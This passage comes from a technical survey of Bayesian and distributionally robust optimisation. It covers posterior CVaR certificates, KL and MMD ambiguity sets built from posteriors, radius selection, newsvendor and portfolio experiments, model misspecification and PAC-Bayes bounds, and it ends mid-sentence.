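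The highest expected loss among models with mass of at least δp can be a better certificate than the CVaR. Each of these models satisfies the CVaR inequality, so the maximum is never above the CVaR, and it is valid under the same condition. The CVaR also gives some weight to models with mass below δp.

The probability 1 − δ is over data generated by the true model, so the guarantee doesn't require anyone to believe the prior. The observations don't have to be independent, as long as each model gives probabilities for the next observation given the earlier ones. If the observations are independent and the models are all different, the true model's posterior mass tends to 1. Any fixed α below 1 then works once there is enough data, though the theorem does not give the sample size needed.

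The guarantee requires a very small α. If three models have equal prior probability and δ = 0.05, α is 1/60. With posterior masses of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the bound is the largest expected loss, 10. If more data change the masses to 0.95, 0.045 and 0.005, the bound falls to 5.1, compared with a posterior mean of 1.1. With a million models of equal prior probability, α is 5 × 10⁻⁸, and the bound stays at the largest expected loss until the worst model's posterior mass falls below α.

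### Continuous parameters

When a parameter is continuous, a smooth prior gives each value zero mass, so p = 0 and the bound becomes the largest expected loss over the whole parameter range. Using the mass of a small region around the true value doesn't repair the proof, because the inverse mass of a region is a supermartingale when the true value is a random draw from the prior within that region, but need not be one for each fixed value.

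Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement*, use densities instead. They prove that the prior density divided by the posterior density, both taken at the true value, is a martingale, meaning that its average stays constant. It starts at 1, so Ville's inequality gives, with probability at least 1 − δ and at all times,

posterior density at the true value > δ · prior density at the true value

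The values that satisfy this condition form a confidence set, and the largest expected loss over the set is an upper bound on the true expected loss. Any prior that is positive everywhere gives a valid set, but a prior far from the truth gives a wider one. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) describes an extension to improper priors, whose total mass is infinite. An older method, which *Confidence Estimation via Sequential Likelihood Mixing* (2025) traces to Robbins in 1970, replaces the prior with a running sequence of estimates.

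For the learner with five draws and a uniform prior on the severe-loss probability q, the confidence set at δ = 0.05 contains every q below 0.62. The posterior CVaR of q at α = 0.05 is 0.48. This is a tighter upper bound than 0.62 and is still above the true value of 0.2, but Ville's inequality does not guarantee that the posterior CVaR bounds the true value.

For continuous parameters, posterior CVaR is guaranteed to be an upper bound on the true expected loss when the posterior puts a mass of α or more on parameter values whose expected loss is at least the true one. The learner's posterior puts 26% of its mass above 0.2, so the guarantee holds for this sample at any α up to 0.26. A sample with unusually few severe losses can leave too little mass on those values.

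### The large-sample form

With many independent observations, the posterior of a well-behaved model is close to a normal distribution whose width shrinks like 1/√n. H(x, θ) is then nearly linear in θ over the values that matter, so it is nearly normal too. Wu and colleagues obtain

posterior VaR_α ≈ posterior mean + z_α · σ_x/√n
posterior CVaR_α ≈ posterior mean + k_α · σ_x/√n

where z_α and k_α are the VaR and CVaR of a standard normal distribution. The term σ_x/√n is the approximate posterior standard deviation of the expected loss. It is large when the expected loss is sensitive to the parameter or when each observation carries little information about it. Formally, σ_x² = gᵀI⁻¹g, where g is the gradient of H with respect to θ and I is the Fisher information, the information about θ in one observation.

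Wu and colleagues also prove that the posterior mean's error is approximately normal with standard deviation σ_x/√n. The failure rates for a decision fixed in advance follow from this:

| Tail fraction α | VaR multiple z_α | VaR bound fails | CVaR multiple k_α | CVaR bound fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.84 | 20% | 1.40 | 8% |
| 0.05 | 1.64 | 5% | 2.06 | 2% |
| 0.01 | 2.33 | 1% | 2.67 | 0.4% |

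In large samples, a posterior CVaR at α = 0.05 therefore behaves like a one-sided 98% confidence limit, but only at a single sample size chosen in advance. If an analyst recomputes it after every observation, it will eventually fail to bound the true value.

If the best decision is unique, the same rates apply when comparing the lowest posterior CVaR with the lowest achievable expected loss. If several decisions tie for best, the optimiser's curse returns. For example, if ten decisions tie and their errors are independent and equally large, the lowest posterior CVaR at α = 0.05 falls below the lowest achievable expected loss in about 18% of large samples.

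In small samples the margin can largely determine the decision. In Wu and colleagues' example, with n = 20 and α = 0.01, the method may minimise almost only σ_x and so choose the decision whose expected loss is easiest to estimate. Their proofs also assume a closed and bounded parameter range, which many standard priors don't satisfy.

The margin is often smaller than one based on the sample average, because the model family adds information. Suppose that outcomes are normal with a known standard deviation of 1 and an unknown mean whose true value is 0, and that the loss is 1 when the outcome exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise. The loss has a standard deviation of 0.037, but σ_x is 0.0044, so the same multiple gives a margin about an eighth as wide. The margin is narrower entirely because the model assumes a normal tail. If the true distribution lies outside the family, the margin can shrink to zero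 around the wrong value. To address this, Shapiro and colleagues take the worst case over distributions near each model before averaging over the posterior.

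## How is an ambiguity set built from a posterior?

Several methods use the posterior to build an ambiguity set that also contains distributions outside the model family. They differ mainly in whether they take the worst case around each model, the posterior itself, or one distribution that summarises it.

They are easy to compare in the three-model example, where the models have posterior masses of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and give a 5%, 15% and 50% chance, respectively, of losing 20 instead of 0. The posterior mean loss is 2.3.

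### A worst case around each model

Shapiro and colleagues call their method Bayesian-DRO. It puts a KL ball of radius r around each model P_θ, finds the worst-case mean in each ball, and averages the results over the posterior:

minimise over x: posterior average of { the largest E_Q[ ℓ(x, Z) ] over all Q with KL(Q‖P_θ) ≤ r }

At r = 0.1, the probability of losing 20 can rise from 5% to 17% under the first model, from 15% to 33% under the second and from 50% to 72% under the third. The worst-case means are 3.46, 6.59 and 14.40, and their posterior average is 5.18.

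For small r, each worst case is roughly the model's mean loss plus √(2r) times its standard deviation. Averaging both terms over the posterior gives

Bayesian-DRO value ≈ posterior mean loss + √(2r) · posterior average of the models' standard deviations

The standard deviations here are 4.36, 7.14 and 10, with a weighted average of 5.48, so the approximation is 2.3 + 0.447 × 5.48 = 4.75, somewhat below the exact value.

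The formula also shows that the margin depends on the spread of losses within each model, not on disagreement between the models, which limits the method. If each model predicted a loss of 1, 3 or 10 with certainty, every KL ball would contain only its own centre. Bayesian-DRO would then return the posterior mean of 2.3 at any radius, even though the decision-maker would not know which loss to expect.

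Bayesian-DRO is an ordinary DRO problem. Its ambiguity set contains every mixture of one distribution from each model's ball, weighted by the posterior masses, and is not a ball around one nominal distribution. For a fixed decision, mixing the models' worst-case distributions with these weights gives the worst case over the set. In the example, this mixture loses 20 with probability 25.9%, so its mean loss is 5.18, which is the Bayesian-DRO value. Dellaporta and colleagues object that an average of worst cases is not itself a worst case and has no single worst-case distribution, but the mixture is such a distribution for a fixed decision.

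Their objection about computation is stronger. The KL dual has a separate multiplier λ for each model, so a solver must sample models from the posterior and then sample outcomes from each model. Shapiro and colleagues drew 100 models in their experiments and 100 outcomes from each, for a total of 10,000 outcomes.

They also describe a variant that takes less computation because it uses one λ for all models. This is equivalent to letting the balls have different radii as long as the average is r. The variant's value is never below that of Bayesian-DRO, and here it is 5.22.

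### A worst case around the posterior

Shapiro and colleagues also consider putting the KL ball around the posterior. The worst case then reweights the models without changing them. The worst-case mean is the EVaR of the expected loss over the posterior, with α = e^(−r). It is 8.87 at α = 0.2, compared with a CVaR of 6.5, and 3.68 at r = 0.1.

For small r, the margin is √(2r) times the standard deviation of the expected losses across models, which is 2.69 here. This margin covers the disagreement among the models, which Bayesian-DRO leaves out. Every distribution in the set is still a mixture of the original models, so the method protects against a poor prior or an unlucky sample, but not against a model family that is wrong altogether.

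### A worst case around the posterior predictive

Dellaporta and colleagues' DRO with Bayesian ambiguity sets (DRO-BAS) has two versions. The predictive version uses a KL ball around the posterior predictive P_n. The worst-case expected loss over this ball has the usual KL dual, with the expectation of e^{L/λ} taken under P_n.

In the example, the predictive probability of losing 20 is 11.5%. At r = 0.1 it can rise to 27.9%, which gives a worst-case mean of 5.59.

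The predictive variance is 40.71, the sum of the average variance within the models (33.5) and the variance of their expected losses (7.21), which gives a standard deviation of 6.38. At the same radius, the predictive version is never below Bayesian-DRO, whatever the models, because KL divergence is convex. If each model's worst-case distribution is within r of that model, the mixture of these distributions is within r of the predictive, so the predictive ball contains every mixture that Bayesian-DRO considers.

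The predictive version can fail to give a finite bound for some of the most common models. If outcomes are normal with unknown mean and variance, the posterior predictive under the standard (conjugate) prior is a Student-t distribution. Its tails are so heavy that, when the loss is linear, E[e^{L/λ}] is infinite for every λ, and so is the dual bound. An exponential model with an unknown rate has the same problem, because its predictive is a heavy-tailed Lomax distribution.

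The worst-case mean is infinite in these cases, so a better dual would not help. Suppose the probability of a loss near M falls like M^(−ν), as it does for a Student-t distribution with ν degrees of freedom. Moving a probability of r/(ν ln M) to losses near M gives a KL divergence of at most about r, because the divergence per unit of probability moved grows only with the logarithm of M. But the move raises the mean by about rM/(ν ln M), which grows without bound as M increases.

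Dellaporta and colleagues avoid an infinite worst-case mean by drawing a finite sample from the predictive distribution and putting the ball around the sample. The worst-case mean then cannot exceed the largest sampled loss. With Student-t tails, however, it keeps growing as the sample gets larger, so the number of simulated outcomes implicitly affects the level of risk aversion.

### A limit on the average divergence

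The other version of DRO-BAS avoids the Student-t problem by moving the posterior average outside the divergence. Its ambiguity set contains every Q for which

posterior average of KL(Q‖P_θ) ≤ r

Here a single Q must be close to the models on average, whereas Bayesian-DRO allows a different Q for each model. Dellaporta and colleagues find the exact worst-case mean for exponential families, but prove only an upper bound for a general family. This bound is the same expression as in Shapiro and colleagues' variant with one shared λ.

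An exponential family is a set of distributions with densities of the form

p(z|η) = h(z) · exp( η · s(z) − A(η) )

where η is called the natural parameter, s(z) is a summary of the outcome, and A(η) makes the total probability 1. The normal and exponential distributions are examples, and so are yes-or-no outcomes such as losing 20 or nothing. The logarithm of the density is linear in η except for the term A(η). Averaging it over the posterior therefore gives the log density at the average parameter η̂, less a constant:

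G = posterior average of A(η) − A(η̂)

Since KL(Q‖P_η) depends on the model only through its log density, it follows that

posterior average of KL(Q‖P_η) = KL(Q‖P_η̂) + G

The set is thus an ordinary KL ball of radius r − G around the model with parameter η̂, and its dual is

worst-case mean = min over λ > 0 of { λ(r − G) + λ ln E_P_η̂[e^{L/λ}] }

Because P_η̂ belongs to the family, it is normal when the models are normal, and the expectation is finite for linear losses.

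G is never negative, because A is convex, and it is the smallest usable radius. If r is below G, no distribution is close enough to the models on average, so the set is empty. The dual then falls without limit as λ grows, so if a solver reports that the problem is unbounded, the radius is too small.

In the three-model example, η is the logarithm of the odds of losing 20. Averaging it gives a model with a loss probability of 8.3%, and G is 0.052. At r = 0.1, subtracting G leaves a radius of 0.048, which gives a worst-case loss probability of 18.0% and a worst-case mean of 3.61.

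The centre of this ball has a mean loss of 1.65, below the posterior mean of 2.3, because averaging log odds gives the pessimistic third model less influence than averaging probabilities does. The "worst case" stays below the posterior mean until the radius r reaches about 0.058, so a user who picks a radius just above the minimum gets a more optimistic figure than with no robustness.

| Ambiguity set | Mean loss at the centre | Standard deviation behind the margin | Worst-case mean at r = 0.1 |
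|---|---|---|---|
| Average KL divergence of at most r | 1.65 | 5.50 | 3.61 |
| KL ball around the posterior | 2.3 | 2.69 | 3.68 |
| Bayesian-DRO | 2.3 | 5.48 | 5.18 |
| KL ball around the posterior predictive | 2.3 | 6.38 | 5.59 |

In large samples G is about k/(2n), where k is the number of parameters and n is the number of observations. An exponential model has one parameter, so with 20 observations G is about 0.025. A normal model for five products has 20 parameters (five means, five variances and ten covariances), so with 20 observations the minimum radius is roughly 0.5.

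Normal outcomes with a linear loss x · Z give a closed form. For a normal loss, λ ln E[e^{L/λ}] is exactly the mean plus the variance divided by 2λ, so the mean-plus-deviation formula holds without approximation:

worst-case mean = μ̂ · x + √(2(r − G)) · √(xᵀΣ̂x)

Here μ̂ and Σ̂ are the mean and covariance matrix of P_η̂, and √(xᵀΣ̂x) is the standard deviation of the loss. This formula requires no sampling. Bayesian-DRO has a similar formula with √(2r) and the posterior average of √(xᵀΣx), but computing that average requires sampling covariance matrices.

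Anyone implementing the method should take G from Dellaporta and colleagues' proofs. Their stated result for the multivariate normal differs from the one they derive in the proof, and their formula for the required radius under an exponential model gives G the wrong sign.

### Choosing the radius

For either version of DRO-BAS, the worst-case mean is an upper bound on the true expected loss if the set contains P*. The required radii are

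predictive version: r ≥ KL(P*‖P_n)
average-divergence version: r ≥ KL(P*‖P_η̂) + G

The predictive version never needs a larger radius than the average-divergence version, again because KL divergence is convex. If the third model in the example is true, the predictive version needs a radius of 0.45 and the average-divergence version needs 0.65. At those radii, both give a bound of exactly 10, the true expected loss. At equal radii, the predictive version always has the larger set and the higher bound, so that comparison makes it look more conservative than it needs to be.

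P* is unknown, so Dellaporta and colleagues suggest estimating the required radius from the data. They attach no failure probability to the estimate. If the family is correct and n is large, standard theory supplies one. The quantity 2n · KL(P*‖P_η̂) then has approximately a chi-squared distribution with k degrees of freedom, so the average-divergence set contains P* with probability about 95% if

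r = (c + k)/(2n)

where c is the 95% point of that distribution. For one parameter c is 3.84, and 20 observations require a radius of 0.12. The margin is then 1.96 standard deviations divided by √n, which is a familiar confidence margin. None of this applies if the family is wrong, because KL(P*‖P_η̂) then stays above a positive minimum however large n is.

Shapiro and colleagues let the radius vary with the model and propose three choices:

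- **Full divergence:** r(θ) = KL(P*‖P_θ). Every ball then reaches P*, so every inner worst case is at least the true expected loss, and so is their average. Estimating this divergence takes a sample that grows exponentially with the dimension of the outcome.
- **Half of that divergence:** They argue that the full radius may be more than the bound needs.
- **Enough for the decision:** r(θ) is the smallest radius at which the ball contains some distribution for which the truly best decision x* is optimal. This follows Blanchet and colleagues' approach to Wasserstein balls. In practice, the decision that minimises the average loss over the data replaces x*.

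The argument for halving contains a mistake. Let D be the average of p*(Z)/p(Z|θ) under P*, minus 1. Shapiro and colleagues show that a radius of D/2 is large enough for the bound, at least approximately, and then treat D as approximately equal to the KL divergence. But for nearby distributions the KL divergence is close to D/2, so their argument supports a radius equal to the full KL divergence. For example, suppose a loss is either 20 or 0, the true probability of losing 20 is 0.2, and a model puts it at 0.15. Then D is 0.0196 and the KL divergence is 0.0090. A ball whose radius is half the KL divergence gives a worst-case mean of 3.70, below the true mean of 4.

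The baker's problem illustrates the decision-based radius. Suppose each loaf short costs 8 and each loaf left over costs 3. The best number of loaves is then the one that covers demand with probability 8/11, about 73%. Any distribution that gives demand up to x* that probability makes x* optimal, whatever it does elsewhere. If true demand is exponential with mean 20, x* is 26 loaves. For a model with mean 30, the full divergence is 0.072, but raising the probability of demand up to 26 from 58% to 73% requires a divergence of only 0.047. The smaller radius is meant to yield a good decision, but the worst-case mean it produces need not be an upper bound.

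Gupta takes another route, searching for the smallest convex set that still bounds the posterior VaR.

### The newsvendor experiments

Shapiro and colleagues tested these radii on the baker's problem with the costs above, repeating each experiment 200 times. In one experiment true demand was exponential with mean 20 and the model was also exponential. In the other, the model was still exponential but true demand was normal with mean 10 and standard deviation 10, truncated at zero. With 20 observations, the results on the true distribution were:

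| Method | Wrong model: mean cost | Wrong model: variance | Correct model: mean cost | Correct model: variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss over the data | 32.2 | 754 | 80.7 | 10,570 |
| Posterior mean loss (r = 0) | 32.2 | 833 | 80.2 | 10,774 |
| Bayesian-DRO, decision-based radius | 33.2 | 601 | 80.2 | 8,969 |
| Bayesian-DRO, half the divergence | 36.2 | 485 | 82.7 | 8,068 |
| Bayesian-DRO, full divergence | 38.6 | 479 | 86.2 | 7,471 |
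| True distribution known | 31.0 | 641 | 77.7 | 9,761 |

The decision-based radius did best overall. With the correct model, it cut the variance by 17% compared with minimising the posterior mean loss and barely raised the mean cost. With the wrong model, it cut the variance by 28% and raised the mean cost by 3%. The full divergence was much more expensive. With the wrong model, it raised the mean cost by 20%, and the variance was barely lower than with half the radius. It led the baker to make 24 loaves on average, when the best number was 17, because running short costs more than having loaves left over.

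Using the full divergence as the radius increased the mean cost even more with three products and ten observations, again with exponential models for truncated normal demand. The estimated divergence averaged 1.05, and the mean cost was 255, compared with 184 for the posterior mean loss and 198 for the decision-based radius.

Shapiro and colleagues also compared Bayesian-DRO with methods centred on the data. Bayesian-DRO had a better trade-off between mean and variance than a KL ball around the empirical distribution in almost all their experiments, which they attribute to its ability to account for demands that were not in the data. It did better than a type-2 Wasserstein ball when the assumed exponential family was correct and worse when it was wrong.

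Dellaporta and colleagues then compared Bayesian-DRO with DRO-BAS, giving both methods the same number of simulated outcomes (25, 100 or 900). They ran 500 repetitions, each with 20 training observations and 50 test points, for 24 radii between 0.001 and 1. Bayesian-DRO has to split the simulated outcomes across models, so with 25 it could draw five from each of five models, while DRO-BAS draws all 25 from one distribution.

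- **Five products, correct normal model:** Both versions of DRO-BAS dominated Bayesian-DRO. For every radius of Bayesian-DRO, some radius of DRO-BAS had both a lower mean cost and a lower variance.
- **One product, correct exponential model:** DRO-BAS dominated only when Bayesian-DRO used a radius of at least 0.5 with 25 or 100 simulated outcomes. Otherwise the methods had the same trade-off.
- **One product, normal model for truncated normal demand:** The average-divergence version dominated both other methods with 25 or 100 simulated outcomes. With 900, all three performed similarly.

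Much of the advantage therefore comes from needing fewer simulations. The worst-case mean over five outcomes can't exceed the largest of them, so Bayesian-DRO represents each model's tail poorly when the inner sample is small. The paper describes solve times as broadly comparable for a given number of simulated outcomes, but its table shows Bayesian-DRO taking between 1.2 and about 4 times as long, though never much more than a second.

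Both papers evaluate the methods by the mean and variance of the cost, which measure how well the decisions performed but not how often the optimised worst case was an upper bound.

### The portfolio experiment

The closed form makes a bigger difference for linear losses and normal models. Dellaporta and colleagues used 1,363 weeks of returns for 28 stocks from the Dow Jones index. They fitted a normal model to 52 weeks of returns, chose a portfolio without short positions, and held it for the next 12 weeks. They then moved the window forward and repeated the process, which gave 109 test periods.

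The average-divergence version and Bayesian-DRO had similar trade-offs between mean and variance and broadly comparable cumulative returns. Both dominated the predictive version, which drew 3,600 outcomes from the Student-t predictive. Dellaporta and colleagues think this is because the other two methods compute the mean exactly, while the predictive version estimates it from samples. The predictive's heavy tails may also have contributed, since a few extreme simulated returns can greatly affect the worst case.

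The paper reports two sets of average solve times that do not agree:

| Method | Seconds, according to the table | Seconds, according to the text |
|---|---|---|
| Average-divergence version | 0.01 | 0.012 |
| Predictive version | 1.34 | 0.213 |
| Bayesian-DRO, 900 sampled covariance matrices | 4.47 | 3.381 |

Sampling for Bayesian-DRO takes about 13 times as long as for the predictive version according to the table, and 28 times as long according to the text. Either way, the average-divergence version was hundreds of times faster to solve than Bayesian-DRO and performed about as well. It is less certain that the predictive version is much faster to solve than Bayesian-DRO, because the ratio of their solve times is 3 in the table and 16 in the text.

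### A Wasserstein radius from a credible set

A posterior can also set the radius of a Wasserstein ball. Noguer i Alonso centres the ball on the model with the posterior mean parameter θ̂. Let q be the distance from θ̂ within which the parameter lies with posterior probability 1 − δ, and let K be the greatest Wasserstein distance that the model's distribution can move per unit change in the parameter. The credible radius is

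r = K · q

The posterior probability that the ball contains the true model is then at least 1 − δ. For normal returns with an unknown covariance matrix, no single K works for all parameter values, because K grows without limit as the variance in some direction approaches zero. Noguer i Alonso therefore restricts K to a region of the parameter space and lowers the guarantee by the posterior probability that the parameters lie outside that region.

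For example, if an asset's returns are normal with a known standard deviation of 2 percentage points, then after 52 observations and with a flat prior, the posterior standard deviation of the mean is 0.277. Changing the mean shifts the whole distribution by the same amount, so K = 1 and the credible radius at δ = 0.05 is 1.96 × 0.277 = 0.54.

Averaging over the posterior has a much smaller effect. The posterior predictive has a standard deviation of 2.02 instead of 2, and its Wasserstein distance from the model at θ̂ is 0.015. Noguer i Alonso shows that for normal models with an unknown mean, this distance shrinks like 1/n, while the credible radius shrinks like 1/√n. Minimising the average loss under the predictive is therefore almost the same as minimising it under the fitted model, even when the parameter is quite uncertain.

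The ball also contains far more distributions than the credible set. In the example, no model in the credible set raises the CVaR of the loss by more than 0.54, but the worst-case CVaR over the ball exceeds the nominal CVaR of 4.1 by r/α, which is 10.9 at α = 0.05. The increase is larger over the ball because the ball includes distributions that change only the tail, whereas a change in the mean shifts every outcome equally.

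However, this guarantee is weaker than the coverage guarantees for balls around the empirical distribution. The guarantee depends on the prior and the family, and the radius shrinks like 1/√n only because of those assumptions. Noguer i Alonso therefore describes the rule as a way to calibrate the radius, not as a certificate.

Simulation results for this calibration rule are encouraging. With simulated returns for 10, 25 and 50 assets, the rule's out-of-sample tail risk was within 3 to 7 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) of an oracle benchmark. The rule used no validation data, yet it also beat a radius tuned on 24 months of it.

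The backtest on 25 Dow Jones stocks was less favourable. It measured performance by the Sharpe ratio, the average return above the risk-free rate divided by the standard deviation of returns. Giving every stock the same weight produced a higher Sharpe ratio than every distributional method tested, before and after trading costs. So did two standard ways of stabilising the estimates, Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage and a Black–Litterman model with no investor views. Noguer i Alonso limits the practical claim to setting a radius without validation data and to how much trading the portfolios need.

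## What if the model, prior or posterior is wrong?

A posterior assigns probability only to the models in its family. If none of them equals P*, more data concentrate the posterior on a wrong distribution. The margin that posterior CVaR adds then shrinks, even though the model error remains.

### Where a misspecified posterior ends up

If one model's KL divergence from P* exceeds another's by ε, its posterior weight relative to the other's shrinks roughly as e^(−nε) as the number n of independent observations grows. The posterior therefore concentrates around the parameter θ* that minimises KL(P*‖P_θ), even if no P_θ equals P*.

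Shapiro and colleagues prove this under conditions chosen to be easy to check:

- The parameter set is convex, closed and bounded, and has an interior.
- The prior density lies between two positive constants.
- P* and every model have positive densities over the whole range of outcomes.
- The model density is continuous in θ, and a function with a finite mean under P* bounds the size of its logarithm.

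For almost every data sequence, the distance from a posterior draw to the set of closest parameters then tends to zero in probability. If θ* is unique and the loss is well behaved, the lowest Bayesian-DRO value converges to the lowest worst-case mean over the ball around P_θ*. (The lemma behind this last step, as printed, also covers functions of θ that jump up at θ* alone, for which it is false. It does hold for continuous functions.)

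*Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* proves a similar result for models with infinitely many parameters. The usual condition for such results is that the prior gives positive mass to every KL neighbourhood of the closest density, but *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin, 2013) gives examples in which that is not enough.

To see the effect on a bound, let the ten losses be the number of machines that fail in a day, and suppose a workshop keeps five spares. Its loss is the number of failures it can't cover, max(Z − 5, 0), which has a true mean of 0.7. An analyst models Z as Poisson, a standard distribution for counts whose variance equals its mean. The closest Poisson distribution has the true mean of 3, but its variance is 3 instead of 9.4, and the expected loss under it is only 0.135. With a flat prior and a sample mean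 of exactly 3, the posterior CVaR of the expected loss is:

| Observations | Posterior CVaR at α = 0.05 | True expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.93 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| 100 | 0.22 | 0.70 |
| 1,000 | 0.16 | 0.70 |

With five observations the bound holds, but only because the posterior is still wide. With a thousand, the bound is less than a quarter of the true loss.

The posterior's width can be wrong even when its centre is right. If the loss is Z itself, the Poisson model gets the mean right in the limit. But the posterior standard deviation of that mean is √(3/n), while the standard deviation of the sample mean is √(9.4/n). Posterior CVaR at α = 0.05 then fails in about 12% of large samples, compared with 2% under a correct model. *Reliable Bayesian Inference in Misspecified Models* (2023) gives the general formula for the estimator's true spread, which differs from the posterior's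 when the model is wrong. A misspecified posterior can also be too wide, and therefore too cautious, according to *Misspecified Bernstein-Von Mises theorem for hierarchical models* (2023). *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (2020) states that a credible set's actual coverage can be arbitrarily far from its nominal level.

### A ball around the wrong model

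A large enough KL ball around the fitted model can repair the workshop's bound. At r = 0.1, the worst-case mean loss around the Poisson distribution with mean 3 is 0.45, which is still too low. The bound reaches 0.7 at a radius of about 0.25, but the ball contains P* only when the radius is at least 0.82.

The posterior does not reveal these numbers, because it depends on the data only through n and the sample mean. A Poisson sample of the same size and mean would produce the same posterior. To detect the problem, the analyst has to check something else, such as the sample variance, which is three times what the model predicts.

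No radius is large enough if P* gives positive probability to an outcome that the model rules out, because KL(P*‖P_θ) is then infinite. This happens if the model allows at most nine failures and P* allows ten. It also happens with an exponential model of demand if the shop closes on some days, because the model gives a demand of exactly zero no probability. The average-divergence set of Dellaporta and colleagues is especially vulnerable, since a single model that rules out ten failures makes the average infinite if it has any posterior mass. The posterior predictive, by contrast, gives ten failures some probability as long as one model with positive mass allows them.

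The coverage argument fails when the divergence is infinite, but the bound can still hold. A large enough ball around the nine-failure model contains distributions that put almost all the probability on nine failures, so the worst-case loss is close to 4, well above 0.7.

### Posteriors over whole distributions

One way to avoid a wrong family is to put the prior on the distribution of outcomes itself. The Dirichlet process is the standard choice. It has a prior guess P₀ and a concentration c, which counts roughly like a number of prior observations. After n observations, the posterior mean distribution is

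c/(c + n) · P₀ + n/(c + n) · (empirical distribution)

The posterior also contains random reweightings of the data around this mean. If the workshop has a thousand observations, with the ten losses in equal proportions, and c is close to zero, the posterior for the mean loss has mean 0.7 and standard deviation 0.049. Its CVaR at α = 0.05 is therefore about 0.80. The Poisson model gave a CVaR of 0.16 for the same sample size and mean.

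This posterior provides little information about outcomes that are missing from the data. If five observations include nothing above 4 and c is close to zero, the posterior puts the workshop's loss at zero with near certainty. With c = 1 and a prior guess P₀ that spreads probability evenly over 0 to 10, the posterior mean loss is 0.23, all of it from P₀.

Wang, Wang and Honorio (2023), in *Learning Against Distributional Uncertainty*, deal with the difficulty of choosing P₀ by taking a worst case over it. They then centre the ball on the data, which gives the objective

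β · (worst-case mean over the ball) + (1 − β) · (mean over the data)

If the ball allows 0.1 of probability to move among the ten losses, the worst-case mean is 4 and the data mean is 3, so putting weight β = 0.3 on the worst case and 0.7 on the data gives 3.3. An ordinary worst case that lets only 0.03 of probability move gives the same value. The method is therefore DRO with a smaller ambiguity set, and the user must choose both β and r.

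Wang and colleagues want to estimate the lowest achievable loss without bias rather than bound it. Their convergence theorem requires β to shrink faster than 1/√n. In large samples under its conditions, the error of the objective for a fixed decision is approximately normal with mean zero, so the objective is below the true expected loss about half the time. The mixture may lead to good decisions, but its value can't serve as a certificate.

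Bariletto and Ho (2024), in *Bayesian Nonparametrics Meets Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization*, keep the whole Dirichlet-process posterior and penalise disagreement within it. They apply a convex, increasing function φ to the expected loss under each distribution and average the results over the posterior. With φ(t) = λe^(t/λ) − λ, the chosen decision is the one that minimises

the largest value of { average expected loss under Q − λ · KL(Q‖posterior) } over all reweightings Q of the posterior

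This replaces the fixed radius of the previous section's KL ball around a posterior with a fixed penalty weight λ on the KL divergence. Suppose two distributions are equally likely. One decision has expected losses of 2 and 4 under them, and another has 0 and 6. Both average 3, but at λ = 2 the penalised values are 3.24 and 4.71, so the method selects the first decision, whose losses vary less.

For losses between 0 and a known maximum, Bariletto and Ho bound the excess risk of the chosen decision. The bound includes a term proportional to 1/λ, so λ must grow with n for the decision to become optimal in the limit. Like the result of Wang and colleagues, this is a guarantee about the quality of the decision, not an upper bound on its loss.

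The exact criterion needs infinitely many random weights, so Bariletto and Ho approximate it. One version cuts off each sampled distribution after T outcomes, which gives an error proportional to ((c + n)/(c + n + 1))^T. With c + n = 1,000, reducing that factor to 1% takes about 4,600 outcomes per sampled distribution. They recommend another version, which spreads the weights more evenly and works with a smaller T.

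In simulations and on three real data sets, the method improved average performance and reduced its variability even more. One test was to estimate a mean from ten good observations and three outliers. The method was compared with unregularised and conventionally regularised methods, so the results don't show whether it works better than using an ordinary ambiguity set.

### Posteriors that resist outliers

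A decision-maker may want to keep a parametric model because it is easy to interpret or fills in outcomes missing from the data. *Decision Making under Model Misspecification* (Dellaporta, O'Hara and Damoulas, 2025) keeps the model but changes how the data determine its parameters. Its method, DRO-RoBAS, draws a distribution from a Dirichlet-process posterior, finds the model closest to it, and repeats this many times. Averaging the resulting models gives a robust posterior predictive, which becomes the centre of the ambiguity set.

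Both "closest" and the ambiguity set are defined using the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) instead of KL divergence. The MMD is the largest difference between a function's means under two distributions, taken over a class of functions with limited roughness. A kernel, which scores how similar two outcomes are, defines the class. If the scores lie between 0 and 1, the MMD never exceeds √2, even when the two distributions share no outcomes. So replacing a fraction η of a distribution shifts it by an MMD of at most √2 · η, however extreme the new outcomes are.

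In an example with 20% outliers, the true, clean distribution was at a KL divergence of 0.38 from the ordinary posterior predictive, while a wrong distribution shifted towards the outliers was at only 0.18. Any KL ball around that predictive large enough to contain the true distribution therefore also contained the wrong one. With the robust predictive and MMD, the true distribution was closer, at 0.55 compared with 0.65 for the wrong one, though this margin is fairly small.

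For a bounded kernel, the worst-case mean is an upper bound on the true expected loss with probability at least 1 − δ if

r ≥ (smallest MMD between P* and the model family) + (a term of order 1/√n)

The first term is unknown, as with KL, but it is always finite and can be estimated. The fitted model's MMD from the data differs from it by at most the sampling error, which also shrinks like 1/√n. But an MMD ball centred on the data needs no model and only a radius of order 1/√n, so the robust predictive needs the larger radius when the model is wrong and the data are clean.

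The case for DRO-RoBAS is stronger when some training data are corrupt but the decision will be applied to clean outcomes. The distance between the robust predictive distribution and the clean model is then at most 4η plus a term of order 1/√n. This case assumes that the outliers are errors. If they are rare disasters that can happen again, discounting them removes losses that a tail bound should cover.

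Dellaporta and colleagues tested the methods on the baker's problem, using 20 observations and 100 repetitions. When demand had two peaks and the model had one, DRO-RoBAS did much better than the KL-based Bayesian methods, but only about as well as the data-centred MMD ball. With 10% or 20% contamination in the training data, DRO-RoBAS had the best trade-off between mean cost and variance. With a correct model and no contamination, both versions of DRO-BAS did better than DRO-RoBAS.

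DRO-RoBAS is also slower. Solving its dual means finding a smooth function that lies on or above the loss everywhere, much like the quadratic for moment sets. The solver enforces this condition at only finitely many points, so the computed value can fall below the true worst case.

### PAC-Bayes bounds on CVaR

PAC-Bayes theory bounds the losses of predictors directly, so its bounds don't depend on whether a model is right. The learner fixes a distribution π₀ over predictors before seeing the data, and may then use the data in any way to choose any other distribution π. These are called the "prior" and "posterior", but π₀ doesn't have to express a true belief, and π doesn't have to come from Bayes' rule.

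Mhammedi, Guedj and Williamson (2020), in *PAC-Bayesian Bound for the Conditional Value at Risk*, prove such a bound for independent observations and losses between 0 and 1. Let Ĉ be the CVaR over the data after averaging each observation's loss over π. Let N be log₂(n/α) rounded up, and define

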